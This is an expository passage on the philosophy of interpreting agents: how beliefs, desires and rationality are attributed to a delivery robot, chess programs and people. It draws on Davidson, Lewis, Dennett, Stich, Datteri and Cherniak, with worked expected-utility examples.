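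The experiment also left out the hardest part of the receptionist's problem, because Baker and colleagues assumed that the dot could perceive everything in the maze. Its beliefs therefore always matched the facts, and only its goal was unknown. They sketched a more general version in which beliefs depend on what the agent can perceive, but did not build it. The abstract of an earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), describes using inferred goals to predict what an agent will do when its surroundings change. If the agent's beliefs are unknown too, the observer also has to know whether the change will affect them.

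The receptionist could work out exact values for both numbers from enough trips. Suppose the time the long route takes depends on the destination, while the short route always takes the same time. At night, she finds that the robot takes the long route only when it takes less than 3.4 minutes. She can solve 2 + 7*p* = 3.4 to get a *p* of 0.2. On busy mornings, the robot changes routes at 6.4 minutes, which is 3 minutes more than at night, so *c* is 3.

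### Why choices do not separate probability from value

This calculation assumed that a minute matters equally to the robot whether or not the short corridor is blocked. But a minute may matter less when the corridor is blocked, because the workmen may also have closed the offices beside it, so a late parcel does less harm. When the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in this way, we cannot separate what an agent believes from what it values by looking at its choices alone.

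Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together because each possible state affects a choice through the product of belief strength and value. According to Davidson, a choice generally results from how much the agent values the possible consequences and how strongly it believes that they will follow. If an observer doubles the strength of a belief and halves the value of everything that depends on it, the product is the same. The table shows two sets of attitudes that the receptionist could attribute to the robot at night.

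| | Corridor blocked | Corridor open |
|---|---|---|
| First set: strength of belief | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| First set: importance of a minute | 1 | 1 |
| Second set: strength of belief | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second set: importance of a minute | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Product in both sets | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With the first set, the robot thinks that the corridor is probably open and cares equally about every minute. With the second, it thinks the corridor is as likely to be open as not, but cares four times as much about each minute if it is open. Either way, the short corridor totals 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 and the long one totals 5. Changing the lengths of the routes would not distinguish the two sets, because both would still multiply the new times by 0.2 and 0.8.

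An engineer might offer the robot a bet, such as a choice between saving a minute if the corridor is blocked and saving a minute if it is open. The robot would choose the second under both sets of attitudes. It might do so because it thinks the corridor is probably open, or because it values a saved minute more when the corridor is open.

The same method works for any number of states. Let *p*(*s*) be the strength of the agent's belief in state *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) the value it gives to action *a* in that state. An observer can replace *p* with any other probabilities *p*\*, as long as they are above zero in every state, by changing the values to match:

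*u*\*(*a*, *s*) = *u*(*a*, *s*) × *p*(*s*) / *p*\*(*s*)

Multiplying *p*\* by *u*\* then gives the same product as multiplying *p* by *u*, so every action keeps the same expected utility.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, describe a related problem in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which both Lewis and Davidson relied on. They imagine a woman, Karla, who considers two possibilities in which she has a successful career. In one it snows in London, and in the other it snows in Copenhagen. She may well think one more likely than the other. But even someone who knew all her preferences, and knew that they fitted Jeffrey's theory perfectly, could not always work out which. Those preferences determine only products of probability and utility, and different probabilities can give the same products.

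Other decision theories can recover a single set of probabilities, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that each one requires too much of the interpreter or the agent. In Leonard Savage's theory, the agent must have preferences about "constant acts", which have the same consequence in every state of the world. Even a weaker version needs an act with the same consequence whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. James Joyce adds facts about which of two things the agent thinks more likely, but an interpreter cannot learn these from her choices. Richard Bradley uses preferences between conditionals, such as whether a diner would rather learn that if there is chicken there will be white wine, or that if there is beef there will be beer. Offering the diner a choice between the two meals would not reveal this preference.

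These are serious objections to the claim Hattiangadi and Stefánsson set out to test, that behaviour fixes one correct account of a person's mind. The objections matter less to an engineer predicting a robot's route. She may be able to read the robot's estimate of a blockage from its memory, and even if she can't, two accounts that always predict the same route are equally useful to her.

### How much an observer needs to narrow the choice

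Some rival accounts always give the same predictions. If the receptionist scores the robot's options in seconds instead of minutes, all the numbers change but the predicted routes stay the same. Davidson compared the choice between acceptable interpretations to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that critics doubt whether the differences are always so superficial. A predictor has to check whether the rivals would lead her to expect different actions in any situation she is likely to meet.

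Observing more behaviour often rules out some rival interpretations, as the night trip did, especially if the observer can choose which circumstances to change. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) revised his account so that the best interpretation of Karl is the one that works best for his whole kind, at different times and in different possible circumstances. On this approach, the receptionist could also use the routes of every delivery robot of the same model, provided that she allowed for their different experiences. If several interpretations tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those interpretations conflict.

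An interpretation that fits a kind of system can mislead someone about a faulty example of it. Lewis imagines a defective pocket calculator in which an internal state no longer has its usual effects. He would still say that the state stores a particular number, because it does so in other calculators of that model. Someone predicting what this calculator will display would do better to look at the fault.

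Simplicity rules out rival attributions that fit the past only because they were designed to. Davidson discusses Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things observed before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald seen before the date is both green and grue, but nobody should expect later ones to be blue. Similarly, an observer could credit the robot with a wish to avoid people until the end of March and seek them out afterwards. This would fit every trip up to then, but she would have no reason to include the date.

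Another odd rival is the "bubble" interpretation, which Hattiangadi and Stefánsson take from the philosopher Robert Williams. On this interpretation, the agent gives little credence to events outside its immediate surroundings and is indifferent to them. An observer could explain each turn of the robot's wheels by attributing a new desire to it, but she could not predict where the robot would be in five minutes. To predict a whole journey, she needs to attribute attitudes that last for the journey, such as a desire to deliver the parcel.

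When rival sets of beliefs and desires are equally simple, normative attribution, which starts from what the robot ought to believe, can help more than simplicity in choosing between them. If the new receptionist finds the robot's log, she can set *p* at 0.2, as her predecessor did. She can then infer from the busy morning alone that *c* is more than 1.6. The log also gives her a reason to prefer the set in which the robot thinks the corridor is probably open to the one in which it has no idea.

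However, the receptionist has to assume that the robot draws the same conclusion from the log as she does. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make this objection to Lewis's use of charity, arguing that an interpreter who knows what evidence a person has received also needs to know how that person interprets it and what they believed beforehand. Suppose the robot's planner counts only the last five trips, and three of them were blocked. Its *p* is then 0.6, and it would take the long corridor on the busy morning even if *c* were zero. The receptionist would discover her mistake on the night trip, because with a *p* of 0.6 the short corridor totals 6.2 minutes even when it is empty. She can therefore use what the robot does to check her idea of what it ought to believe.

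Rival attributions that pass all these tests can still predict different behaviour when something new happens. The two sets of attitudes with the same products are an example. New evidence about the corridor may not distinguish them. If the robot receives a message that is twice as likely when the corridor is blocked, its *p* should rise from 0.2 to 1/3 under the first set and from 0.5 to 2/3 under the second, but both sets will still predict the same routes. A new instruction can distinguish them. If, before any such message, the manager tells the robot to treat every minute as equally important, even during building work, the robot will continue to take the short corridor at night under the first set. Under the second, the total for the short corridor becomes 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5 minutes, and the robot will switch to the long one.

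The robot may be willing to spend 3 minutes avoiding people, or it may not mind them but believe that they will slow it down by 3 minutes. The first explanation uses a desire where the second uses a belief, and both predict the same route on every busy morning. Their predictions would differ if the long corridor closed for a week and the robot, driving through the crowd every day, found that it lost no time. When the long corridor reopened, a robot that wants to avoid people should go back to it, while one that only expected a delay should keep using the short one.

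## From beliefs and desires to a predicted action

Suppose the receptionist has settled both numbers for the delivery robot. It believes to degree 0.2 that the short corridor is blocked, so *p* is 0.2, and it doesn't mind people, so *c* is 0. She still can't predict what it will do, because a robot with those beliefs and desires could take the long corridor anyway, or neither corridor. To make a prediction, she has to add the rationality assumption, that the robot does what its beliefs and desires make reasonable.

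Dennett argued in 1971 that attributing beliefs to a system has no predictive power unless the observer also assumes that the system believes what follows from them. Otherwise she can't rule out that it will do "something utterly stupid". In his example, a mouse has to get from "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left" to staying away from the left. The observer can treat the second as a belief, or as a rule that takes the mouse straight from seeing the cat to avoiding it, and her prediction is the same either way. But she can't treat every rule as a belief, because the mouse would then need a further belief about what to conclude from its beliefs, another about that one, and so on, and would never move.

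The assumption lets an observer predict actions as well as movements. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take four steps forward and press a bar for food. If the experimenter moves the bar an inch further away, anyone who thinks that the mouse wants food and that it expects to get food from the bar will predict a fifth step. Someone who knows only the sequence of movements will predict that the mouse will jab its nose into empty air.

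### What Dennett leaves undefined

Dennett never defines rationality. "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say," he writes in *The Intentional Stance*, in a passage that Datteri quotes. He does reject two possible definitions, deductive closure and logical consistency.

A system's beliefs are deductively closed if it believes everything that follows from what it believes. No real system could meet this standard. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, yet no chess program has worked out the answer. A system is logically consistent if its beliefs never contradict one another. If the delivery robot stored one length for a corridor in its map and another in its log, its beliefs would be inconsistent, but the receptionist could still predict every trip that didn't depend on that corridor.

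A prediction doesn't need a definition of rationality when every sensible account of rationality gives the same answer. Dennett bets that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He allows for a few who mishear, misspeak or are being difficult. He would expect the same of any Martians he could talk to, because he assumes only that those he asks can get the answer right and want to. For the same reason, we can't learn how mathematicians' brains work from the prediction's success.

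In harder cases, two observers can agree about everything a system believes and wants and still disagree about what it will do, because more than one way of choosing is arguably rational. One observer might expect the delivery robot to take the short corridor because it is faster on average. The other might expect it to take the long corridor because that route takes 5 minutes at worst, compared with 9 for the short one.

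### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard way to make the assumption exact. The observer lists the actions open to the agent and the states of the world that could affect how they turn out. With *p*(*s*) again for the strength of the agent's belief in state *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the value of action *a* in that state, the expected utility of an action is

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

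where Σ means that she adds up the products for all the states. She then predicts that the agent will take the action with the highest total.

The delivery robot has two actions and two states. It wants to save time and doesn't mind people, so she can use minus the number of minutes as the utility of each result:

EU(short corridor) = 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−9) = −3.4

EU(long corridor) = 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−5) = −5

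These are the earlier 3.4 and 5 minutes with the sign reversed, so she again predicts the short corridor. She is predicting only which corridor the robot will choose, so she is still right if it takes the short one, meets a row of desks and spends 9 minutes on the trip.

Utility need not be proportional to time. If a parcel has to arrive within 8 minutes and there is no benefit to delivering it earlier, the receptionist should assign a utility of 1 to arriving in time and 0 to arriving late. The short corridor then has an expected utility of 0.8 and the long one has 1, so she should expect the robot to take the long corridor. Its belief about the blockage is the same as before. "It wants to deliver the parcel" described the robot's desire too vaguely for her to predict which route it would take.

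Datteri points out that Dennett never linked his theory to decision theory, and that the link would not by itself give precise predictions. The observer would still have to specify which actions are possible, how to work out their consequences and how to assign utilities to them. The receptionist can sometimes settle these questions by watching the robot. For example, a robot that always chose the route with the least bad worst case would never enter the short corridor unless it was certain that the way was clear. If the robot's log includes blocked trips and it goes in anyway, she can rule out that way of choosing.

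### Clear choices, near-ties and unknown options

The receptionist's prediction for *p* = 0.2 doesn't depend on getting *p* exactly right. With *c* at 0, the robot should prefer the short corridor until *p* reaches about 0.43, so she would still have been right if its actual *p* were 0.4. In some chess positions, an observer can predict the computer's move knowing even less. If the computer has only one legal move, the observer doesn't need to know what it wants. If it has several but only one avoids checkmate, the observer needs to know only that it is trying not to lose.

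If *p* is 0.42, the expected time is 4.94 minutes by the short corridor and 5 minutes by the long one. The robot should still take the short corridor, but the advantage is less than four seconds. An error of 0.01 in her estimate of *p*, or a small amount of randomness in how the robot chooses, could make the prediction wrong. She should admit that the robot might take either corridor. The choice hardly affects its expected delivery time, but it may matter a great deal to her if she is waiting in one of the corridors to hand it a second parcel.

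She can also be wrong because she doesn't know all the robot's options. Suppose it can also take the goods lift and a basement passage, a route that always takes 3 minutes. When *p* is 0.2, this route is better than either corridor, and she will see the robot in neither. Knowing more about its beliefs about the short corridor would not have helped her. But she can still predict prompt deliveries without knowing how the robot makes them. The short corridor was available with an expected time of 3.4 minutes, so a rational robot that chose another route must have expected it to be at least as fast.

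### Predicting a win without the moves

Similarly, someone playing a much stronger chess program can be almost certain that it will win but have little idea how.

A club player can't predict every move of a much stronger program by working out the best move in each position. If she could, she could play those moves herself and be as strong as the program. She could find out its moves by running a copy, but then she would be relying on the copy's computation instead of reasoning about the program's goals.

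If she guesses each of the program's moves correctly half the time, and each guess is independent, her chance of predicting all of its moves in a 40-move game is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Predicting that the program will win is much easier, because a vast number of different games end with the program winning. She needs to know only that the program is trying to win, that a win is possible from the starting position, and that the program is better than its opponent at finding one.

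Chess ratings give a rough idea of how certain she can be. In the Elo system, which chess federations use, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 0.91 points per game, and one rated 800 points above should score about 0.99. An observer can use this formula without considering the players' goals, because ratings come from past results. The intentional stance is more useful when circumstances change. If a coach sets a chess program to play for a draw so that a child will enjoy the game, the program's rating stays the same, but an observer who knows about the new goal will stop expecting a win.

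If a chess program with an excellent record gives up its queen for no reason that a weaker observer can see, she should suspect that she has missed something before she suspects a fault. But she can explain away almost any single move this way, so she has to test her opinion of the program against the results of whole games.

### Beliefs without rationality

Datteri argues that attributing mental states to a robot and thinking it rational are independent, so an observer can do either without the other. In his example, a pedestrian sees a driverless car coming and attributes to it a desire not to hurt anyone. Whether she steps into the road depends on whether she also expects the car to act sensibly on that desire, which she may not if she thinks only people are rational.

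His main example is a vacuum cleaner that wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. He lists six rules that an observer could use to connect such attitudes to behaviour or further beliefs.

| Rule | Content | Example of a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | The robot does the most rational thing, given its beliefs and desires | It turns towards the kitchen |
| B | It does the least rational thing | It does something that leaves it uncharged |
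| C | If it wants to recharge and believes that the station is in the kitchen, it turns towards the kitchen | It turns towards the kitchen |
| D | The same as C, for any room | It turns towards whichever room it believes contains the station |
| E | If it believes *a* and "if *a* then *b*", it comes to believe *b* | From "today is Friday" and "if today is Friday, it is laundry day", it concludes that it is laundry day |
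| F | If it believes *b* and "if *a* then *b*", it comes to believe *a* | From "it is laundry day" and the same conditional, it concludes that today is Friday |

Only A and B mention rationality. An observer can use E and F to predict the robot without knowing that E is a valid form of inference and F is a fallacy. Someone who had never studied logic, or who thought E was irrational, would still predict from E that the robot will think it is laundry day. Datteri calls C to F law-like because they connect the robot's states as a law of nature connects events, without reference to what the robot ought to do.

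An observer who uses A and one who uses D will both expect the robot to turn towards the kitchen. Their predictions differ when the second observer adds further rules. She may think that under certain conditions the robot drives away from the kitchen, slows down, or turns in a full circle and stops. Driving away seems irrational, and the other two are not clearly rational or irrational. The first observer would predict none of them from the robot's original attitudes alone. If the robot drove away, he could still defend A afterwards by attributing another belief to it, for example that there is a more powerful docking station in the dining room, in the opposite direction. But to predict that the robot would drive away, he would have to think of this belief beforehand.

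The two observers would also differ if the robot knew about two docking stations, one in the kitchen and one in the hall. Rule D then implies that the robot will turn towards both, while the observer using A can ask which station is nearer or charges faster. A law-like rule is exact in the situations it was written for but often useless in others.

Datteri's rules show that Dennett went too far in claiming that beliefs predict nothing without rationality. Rule C predicts a particular turn without assuming rationality. But the observer has to learn each law-like rule from a source such as the manual, the code or long observation, while she can apply A to a robot on its first day. Dennett himself had described how an observer might move from one method to the other. If a creature follows a rule of logic on some subjects but not others, she can replace the general rule with a separate one for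 each subject where it holds. Prediction becomes more cumbersome with each replacement, and eventually she is using the design stance. Datteri doubts that "design stance" is the right name, since Dennett's design stance does not involve beliefs and desires, and suggests that there may be a "mentalistic design stance" between the two.

If the least rational action is the one with the lowest expected utility, Rule B gives the same predictions as assuming the robot is rational and reversing the sign of every utility, because the action that had the lowest total then has the highest. A robot that wants to recharge and always does the worst thing for that purpose will behave exactly like a robot that wants a flat battery and always does the best thing. Rule B is therefore a weaker alternative to rationality than it looks, and Rules C to F support Datteri's claim better.

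### Rationality without beliefs

The other half of Datteri's argument uses rational analysis, a method John Anderson describes in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991). Anderson derives predictions from the structure of the environment, without needing assumptions about the structure of the mind. In Datteri's account, the investigator states the system's goal, builds a formal model of its environment, makes minimal assumptions about the limits of its computing power or memory, and works out what behaviour would be best. She then compares this prediction with what the system does and revises the analysis if necessary.

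These steps refer to goals but not to desires. An observer can say that a thermostat's goal is to keep a room within a range of temperatures without supposing that it wants anything. Anderson likewise says the goal of human memory is to retrieve information that a person needs from the past. He calls memory's output optimal but makes no claim about the process that produces it.

The receptionist could treat the delivery robot this way. She assumes its goal is fast delivery, and she knows the short corridor was blocked on 4 of the last 20 trips. The best policy for a robot in that building is to use the short corridor, which takes an average of 3.4 minutes. The calculation is the same as before, but 0.2 is now the frequency of blockages in the building, and she has attributed no belief to the robot.

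Her two methods could lead to different predictions if the robot were misinformed. Suppose the building office sends it a false report of work in the short corridor. If the receptionist uses only the frequency of blockages, she will still expect the robot to take the short route, but if she considers what it now believes, she will correctly expect the long one. She could improve the rational analysis by including the office's messages in her model of the environment, along with how often they are true. The best response to a usually reliable message is to act on it, so she would also predict the long route this way. But she would then be keeping track of what information had reached the robot, which is most of what attributing beliefs to it involves.

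### What the InStance questionnaire measures

Datteri's distinction matters for research on how people predict robots, because most studies of the intentional stance have tested only whether people attribute mental states. He considers InStance the most elaborate of the questionnaires used to test this. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) describe how they built it and gave it to 106 Italian speakers.

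InStance has 34 scenarios, each a series of three photographs of iCub, a humanoid robot. Below the photographs are two descriptions, one in terms of mental states and one in terms of mechanism, and the participant moves a slider towards the more plausible one. Scores range from 0 (completely mechanistic) to 100 (completely mentalistic). In one scenario, iCub leans towards a human opponent's cards while he is looking away. One description says that iCub was trying to cheat, and the other says that it was unbalanced for a moment.

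The average was 40.73, slightly on the mechanistic side of 50. Averages for single scenarios ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, so the situation made a large difference. Among the 89 participants unfamiliar with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it. Marchesi and colleagues found no sign that the number of people in the photographs explained the pattern of answers. However, eight of the nine scenarios with averages above 50 showed a person with the robot, compared with 13 of all 34 scenarios. This suggests that a person's presence may make the robot's behaviour look more deliberate.

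The researchers cite an overall average significantly above 0 as evidence that people sometimes choose mentalistic descriptions. This is a weak test, because no score can be below 0 and a few answers away from the mechanistic end are enough to pass it. The spread between scenarios and between participants is better evidence.

Datteri questions whether the two kinds of description are opposites. One of the mechanistic sentences is that iCub tracked a girl's hand movements, but a system that tracks a hand arguably has an internal representation of where the hand is, which is close to a belief. Ratings collected before the main study give him some support. Marchesi and colleagues asked 14 people with philosophy degrees to rate the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, near the middle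 of the scale. The researchers then reworded 15 of the pairs.

Datteri's main objection is that no answer on InStance shows how the participant thinks the robot's mental states lead to action. Someone who says that iCub was trying to cheat may expect it to choose the best moment for another look, or to lean forward whenever an opponent turns away, even if the cards are face down. These beliefs lead to different predictions, but a participant could put the slider in the same place with either one. Marchesi and colleagues wanted a baseline for how often people choose mentalistic descriptions, and InStance can provide that, but it was not meant to test prediction.

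### Testing whether people expect rational action

Datteri suggests an experiment with infants as a better model. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) used habituation, in which experimenters show an infant the same event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, then change something and measure how long the infant looks. Longer looking suggests surprise.

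In the main condition, infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. A comparison group saw the same curved path, but with the obstacle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed both groups the small circle going straight to its goal or jumping as before. Infants in the main condition looked longer at the jump, although novelty alone should have made them look longer at the straight path, which they had never seen. They seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest way available. The comparison group did not show this difference.

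Datteri thinks the experiment tests for both mental states and rationality. Two of the original researchers, Csibra and Gergely, later interpreted it differently. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) proposes that infants have a "principle of rational action", by which an action makes sense if it is the most justifiable way to reach a goal given the physical obstacles. An infant can apply this principle to the circle, the obstacle and the goal as she sees them, without attributing a belief or a desire to the circle. Csibra and Gergely admit that they can't rule out such an attribution. If they are right, the infants illustrate Datteri's independence claim, because they expect rational action from something to which they attribute no mind. But the experiment would then test only the rationality half of the intentional stance.

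Csibra and Gergely add that an observer must consider an agent's beliefs as well as its desires when the agent acts on a false belief. A false-belief task with the delivery robot could therefore test whether people use both. Office staff tell the robot that desks are blocking the short corridor, and participants watch it take the long one for a week. Workmen then remove the desks. In one version the staff tell the robot, and in the other they forget to. Participants then predict the robot's next trip.

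| What the participant assumes | Robot told that the desks have gone | Robot not told |
|---|---|---|
| It acts rationally on its beliefs | Short corridor | Long corridor |
| It acts rationally in view of the facts | Short corridor | Short corridor |
| It always takes the long corridor | Long corridor | Long corridor |

Both versions are needed because, in each one, two of these assumptions lead to the same prediction. A participant who expects the robot to change its route only after it hears the news must be considering what the robot believes and expecting it to act sensibly on that belief.

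## The objection that real systems are not rational

All the receptionist's predictions so far have assumed that the delivery robot adds up its minutes correctly and chooses the lower total. People often get such sums wrong, and so do badly written programs. The American philosopher Stephen Stich thinks this is a serious problem for Dennett's method. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), he points out that we attribute bad reasoning and contradictory beliefs to one another every day. A method that assumes ideal rationality doesn't allow these attributions, so it can't be the method we use.

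### Wrong change

A boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change. Stich's first thought is that the boy is not yet good at sums. If people looked first for missing information or different goals, as Dennett claimed, Stich would begin by wondering whether the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Likewise, when someone fails one of the deceptively hard reasoning puzzles that the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird set their subjects, we assume that the person wanted the right answer and made a mistake.

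Stich also imagines an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he made a mistake calculating the settings by hand. Or perhaps he could see an asteroid through the window, knew its gravity was pulling on the craft, and forgot to allow for it. Both are ordinary explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, but neither could be true of an ideally rational system, which would believe everything that followed from what it knew.

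Desires can be irrational too. Smith knows that chocolate gives him a week of painful hives, but he wants a chocolate bar and buys one anyway. Stich considers this desire irrational. Brown dislikes hot weather and doesn't find spiders pretty, yet he spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for one to add to his collection. His desire is harmless, but it is hard to argue that he *ought* to want a spider, so an observer who followed Dennett's method would not predict the trip.

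Brown's case counts against working out desires from what a system ought to want, but not against the rationality assumption, because an observer who has heard about the hobby can predict the trip in the usual way. The lemonade boy is more of a problem for that assumption, because he knows the price and the value of a quarter and wants to give the right change, but still hands over the wrong amount.

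Stich thinks that if we gave up such explanations, we could no longer describe our own mistakes or how we learn to avoid them, and we would have to dismiss psychologists' research on faulty reasoning as incoherent. Dennett had conceded part of this when he wrote that intentional explanation puts the prediction of lapses "in principle beyond its scope".

One reply, which Stich calls the hard line, keeps the ideal of rationality and argues that real believers come close to it. On the soft line, observers would use a range of stances, each assuming specific weaknesses in memory or reasoning, and find out by experiment which one best predicts a particular system. Stich prefers the soft line, but Dennett had doubts about it. He compared a permitted level of error to an extra rule of chess that would make a game legal if it contained no more than *k* illegal moves.

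A customer who assumes that the boy giving her change subtracts perfectly will expect the right amount, but if she assumes only that he is fairly good at subtraction, she no longer knows what to expect. Dennett later refused to define rationality. This frees him from claiming that the boy must be a perfect reasoner, but it doesn't help the customer predict how much she will get back.

### Predicting errors from the design

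Dennett and Stich argued about this in several papers. Dennett's include "Reply to Professor Stich" (1980) and "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981), which appeared in the same volume of *Philosophical Topics* as Stich's paper.

Dennett accepts that people predict lapses. In a footnote quoted by Stich, he gives the example of someone saying of a chess player, "You watch! He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen". Dennett regards this as a loose generalisation about human weakness. He thinks that giving it rigorous support would turn it into a prediction from the design stance or the physical stance. His general advice, quoted in *Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad*, is to start by assuming perfect rationality and revise "downward as circumstances dictate".

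An observer who relaxes the standard of rationality can still make exact predictions if she knows what kind of error to expect. Suppose a mother has noticed that when her son subtracts, he always takes the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. If a customer pays him for a 7-cent drink with a quarter, she can predict that he will give 22 cents in change instead of 18.

The delivery robot could have a similar fault if its route planner ignored any chance of a blockage below one half. If *p*, the strength of its belief that the short corridor is blocked, is 0.45, the expected time by that route is 2 + 7 × 0.45 = 5.15 minutes, so a rational robot that doesn't mind people would take the long corridor, which takes 5 minutes. The faulty robot would treat 0.45 as 0, expect a journey of 2 minutes and take the short corridor. The fault would change its route only when *p* is between about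 0.43 and 0.5, so a receptionist who didn't know about the fault would still predict most trips correctly.

Someone who knows about the fault still needs to know *p* to predict the route, just as the boy's mother needs to know what he believes about the price. Both combine a belief with a fact about how the believer reasons. Dennett's design stance doesn't involve beliefs, so his reply explains only their use of the second. It leaves out their use of beliefs to predict mistakes, which Stich said people do all the time.

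An observer may also be unable to predict a system from its design. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak estimates that a program representing a whole human mind would contain about three million items, counting words, facts, memories, goals and perceptual and motor patterns. He expects such a program to be full of branches and of quick, inelegant procedures, and argues that nobody could reasonably establish that it was the right one. He admits that his numbers are rough, but the boy's customers clearly can't consult the boy's program, and have to rely on what they have seen of children doing sums. Users of a large program shaped by training are in much the same position.

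### What selection favours

Defending the hard line requires a reason to expect real systems to reason well, and Dennett looked for one in evolution. He argued that an explorer on another planet could take the intentional stance towards the creatures there if she had reason to think that natural selection had shaped them. The idea seems to be that selection favours true beliefs, and therefore rational ways of forming them. Dennett left the argument open-ended, so Stich has to reconstruct it before answering it.

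He replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating a food may do best to treat everything similar as poisonous, even if nearly all of it is safe. The animal loses little by being wrong if there is plenty of other food.

Dennett could answer this example by treating belief as a matter of degree. The animal may think only that each similar food might be poisonous, and that a meal isn't worth the risk. A robot could be cautious in the same way. If an unnecessary stop delays it by 6 seconds and a collision delays it by 10 minutes, it should stop whenever the chance of an obstacle is above 1 in 100. Most of its stops may then be unnecessary, even though its beliefs are accurate.

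An observer can tell a cautious robot from a mistaken one by its other decisions. If the robot logs every stop as a blocked corridor, *p* will rise, and this false belief will make it start taking the long route unnecessarily. Caution about collisions does not affect other decisions in this way.

Stich's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a way of reasoning can be invalid and still usually give the right answer in the environment where it developed. He cites social psychology research on shortcuts that normally serve people well but that people readily apply too widely. So even if selection did favour true beliefs, it would not have to favour rational inference.

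Dennett sometimes seems to suggest that "rational" means whatever natural selection favours. Evolved creatures would then be rational by definition, except when they malfunctioned. But Stich points out that logic and decision theory would no longer help an observer work out what a creature ought to believe. She would need to study its body, its environment and its history, which is the kind of work the intentional stance was supposed to make unnecessary.

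A machine may have no evolutionary history, so an observer needs another reason to think it well designed. For the chess computer, Dennett's reason was the skill of its programmers. For machines that learn, the obvious substitute is training, but Stich's second objection applies here too, because training keeps whatever scored well. Suppose engineers train a robot in a building where workmen block the short corridor every Monday, and it learns to avoid that corridor on Mondays. If they move it to a building with no workmen, it will still avoid the short corridor on Mondays. A receptionist who assumes that it reasons well from what it can now observe will expect it to take the short corridor, and she will be wrong every Monday until she finds out where it was trained.

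### Contradictory beliefs

Dennett has a different reply for cases in which someone's beliefs conflict. A man might sincerely say two things that can't both be true. An observer can insist that he doesn't mean what he says, or she can take his word and attribute irrational beliefs to him. In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett writes that "neither position provides a stable resting place", and that no coherent intentional description of the case exists. He added in 1980 that any evidence for attributing one of two contradictory beliefs is the best sort of evidence against attributing the other. There may then be no further fact about what the man believes, as Dennett held in *True Believers*.

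Stich replies that Dennett uses "intentional description" in two senses. If it means the description of an ideally rational system, then it can't include a contradiction. If it means an ordinary description in terms of beliefs and desires, Dennett is wrong, because we can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance.

Stich thinks the important thing is how obvious the mistake is. He describes Oscar, an engineer whose job is to halt operations that could cause an explosion. Oscar's data logically imply an equation that every safety engineer would recognise as a warning, but he doesn't halt the operation, and there is an explosion. Six months later, a professor at Cambridge proves the theorem needed to derive the equation. Nobody would say that Oscar must have believed the equation all along.

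Otto has a simpler job. He has to memorise a list of instructions, one of which is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. He claims that he had memorised the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Few people would believe him. Most would look for a hidden motive or suspect that he had been asleep.

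Dennett's reply therefore fits Otto much better than Oscar. It also fits some machines. Suppose the delivery robot's route planner uses messages from the building office, while the program that runs its screen uses only the log of earlier trips. After a report of building work, the screen shows "short corridor clear" and the robot takes the long one. The receptionist can no longer treat the whole robot as having a single set of beliefs, and there may be no good answer to whether it believes that the short corridor is clear. But if she knows which program uses which source, she can still predict what the screen will show from the log and where the robot will go from the messages.

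### Minimal rationality

Cherniak had already proposed a standard between perfect rationality and none in *Minimal Rationality* (1981). He begins with two theories of belief that he thinks are useless for prediction. On the first, a person believes whatever statements he would affirm. This puts no limit on contradictions and doesn't require him to infer or do anything as a result, so an observer who knew all his beliefs could predict only what he would agree to. On the second, anyone with a given set of beliefs and desires would take every action that seemed appropriate, which would mean that no human being has any beliefs.

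Cherniak concludes that the standard we use must lie in between:

An agent with particular beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given them.

An action seems appropriate, in his sense, if it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires supposing its beliefs were true. He adds that the agent must not attempt too many inappropriate actions. This condition matters because something that moved at random would eventually do a few appropriate things for any beliefs and desires an observer assigned to it.

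The agent must also make some of the useful inferences from its beliefs and remove some of the contradictions among them. Cherniak imagines someone who believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that he is standing below the dam. If this person never drew conclusions from such beliefs, he would never act on them, and attributing them to him would be pointless. But mathematicians have long wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of arithmetic. They haven't found out, and nobody denies on those grounds that they believe the axioms.

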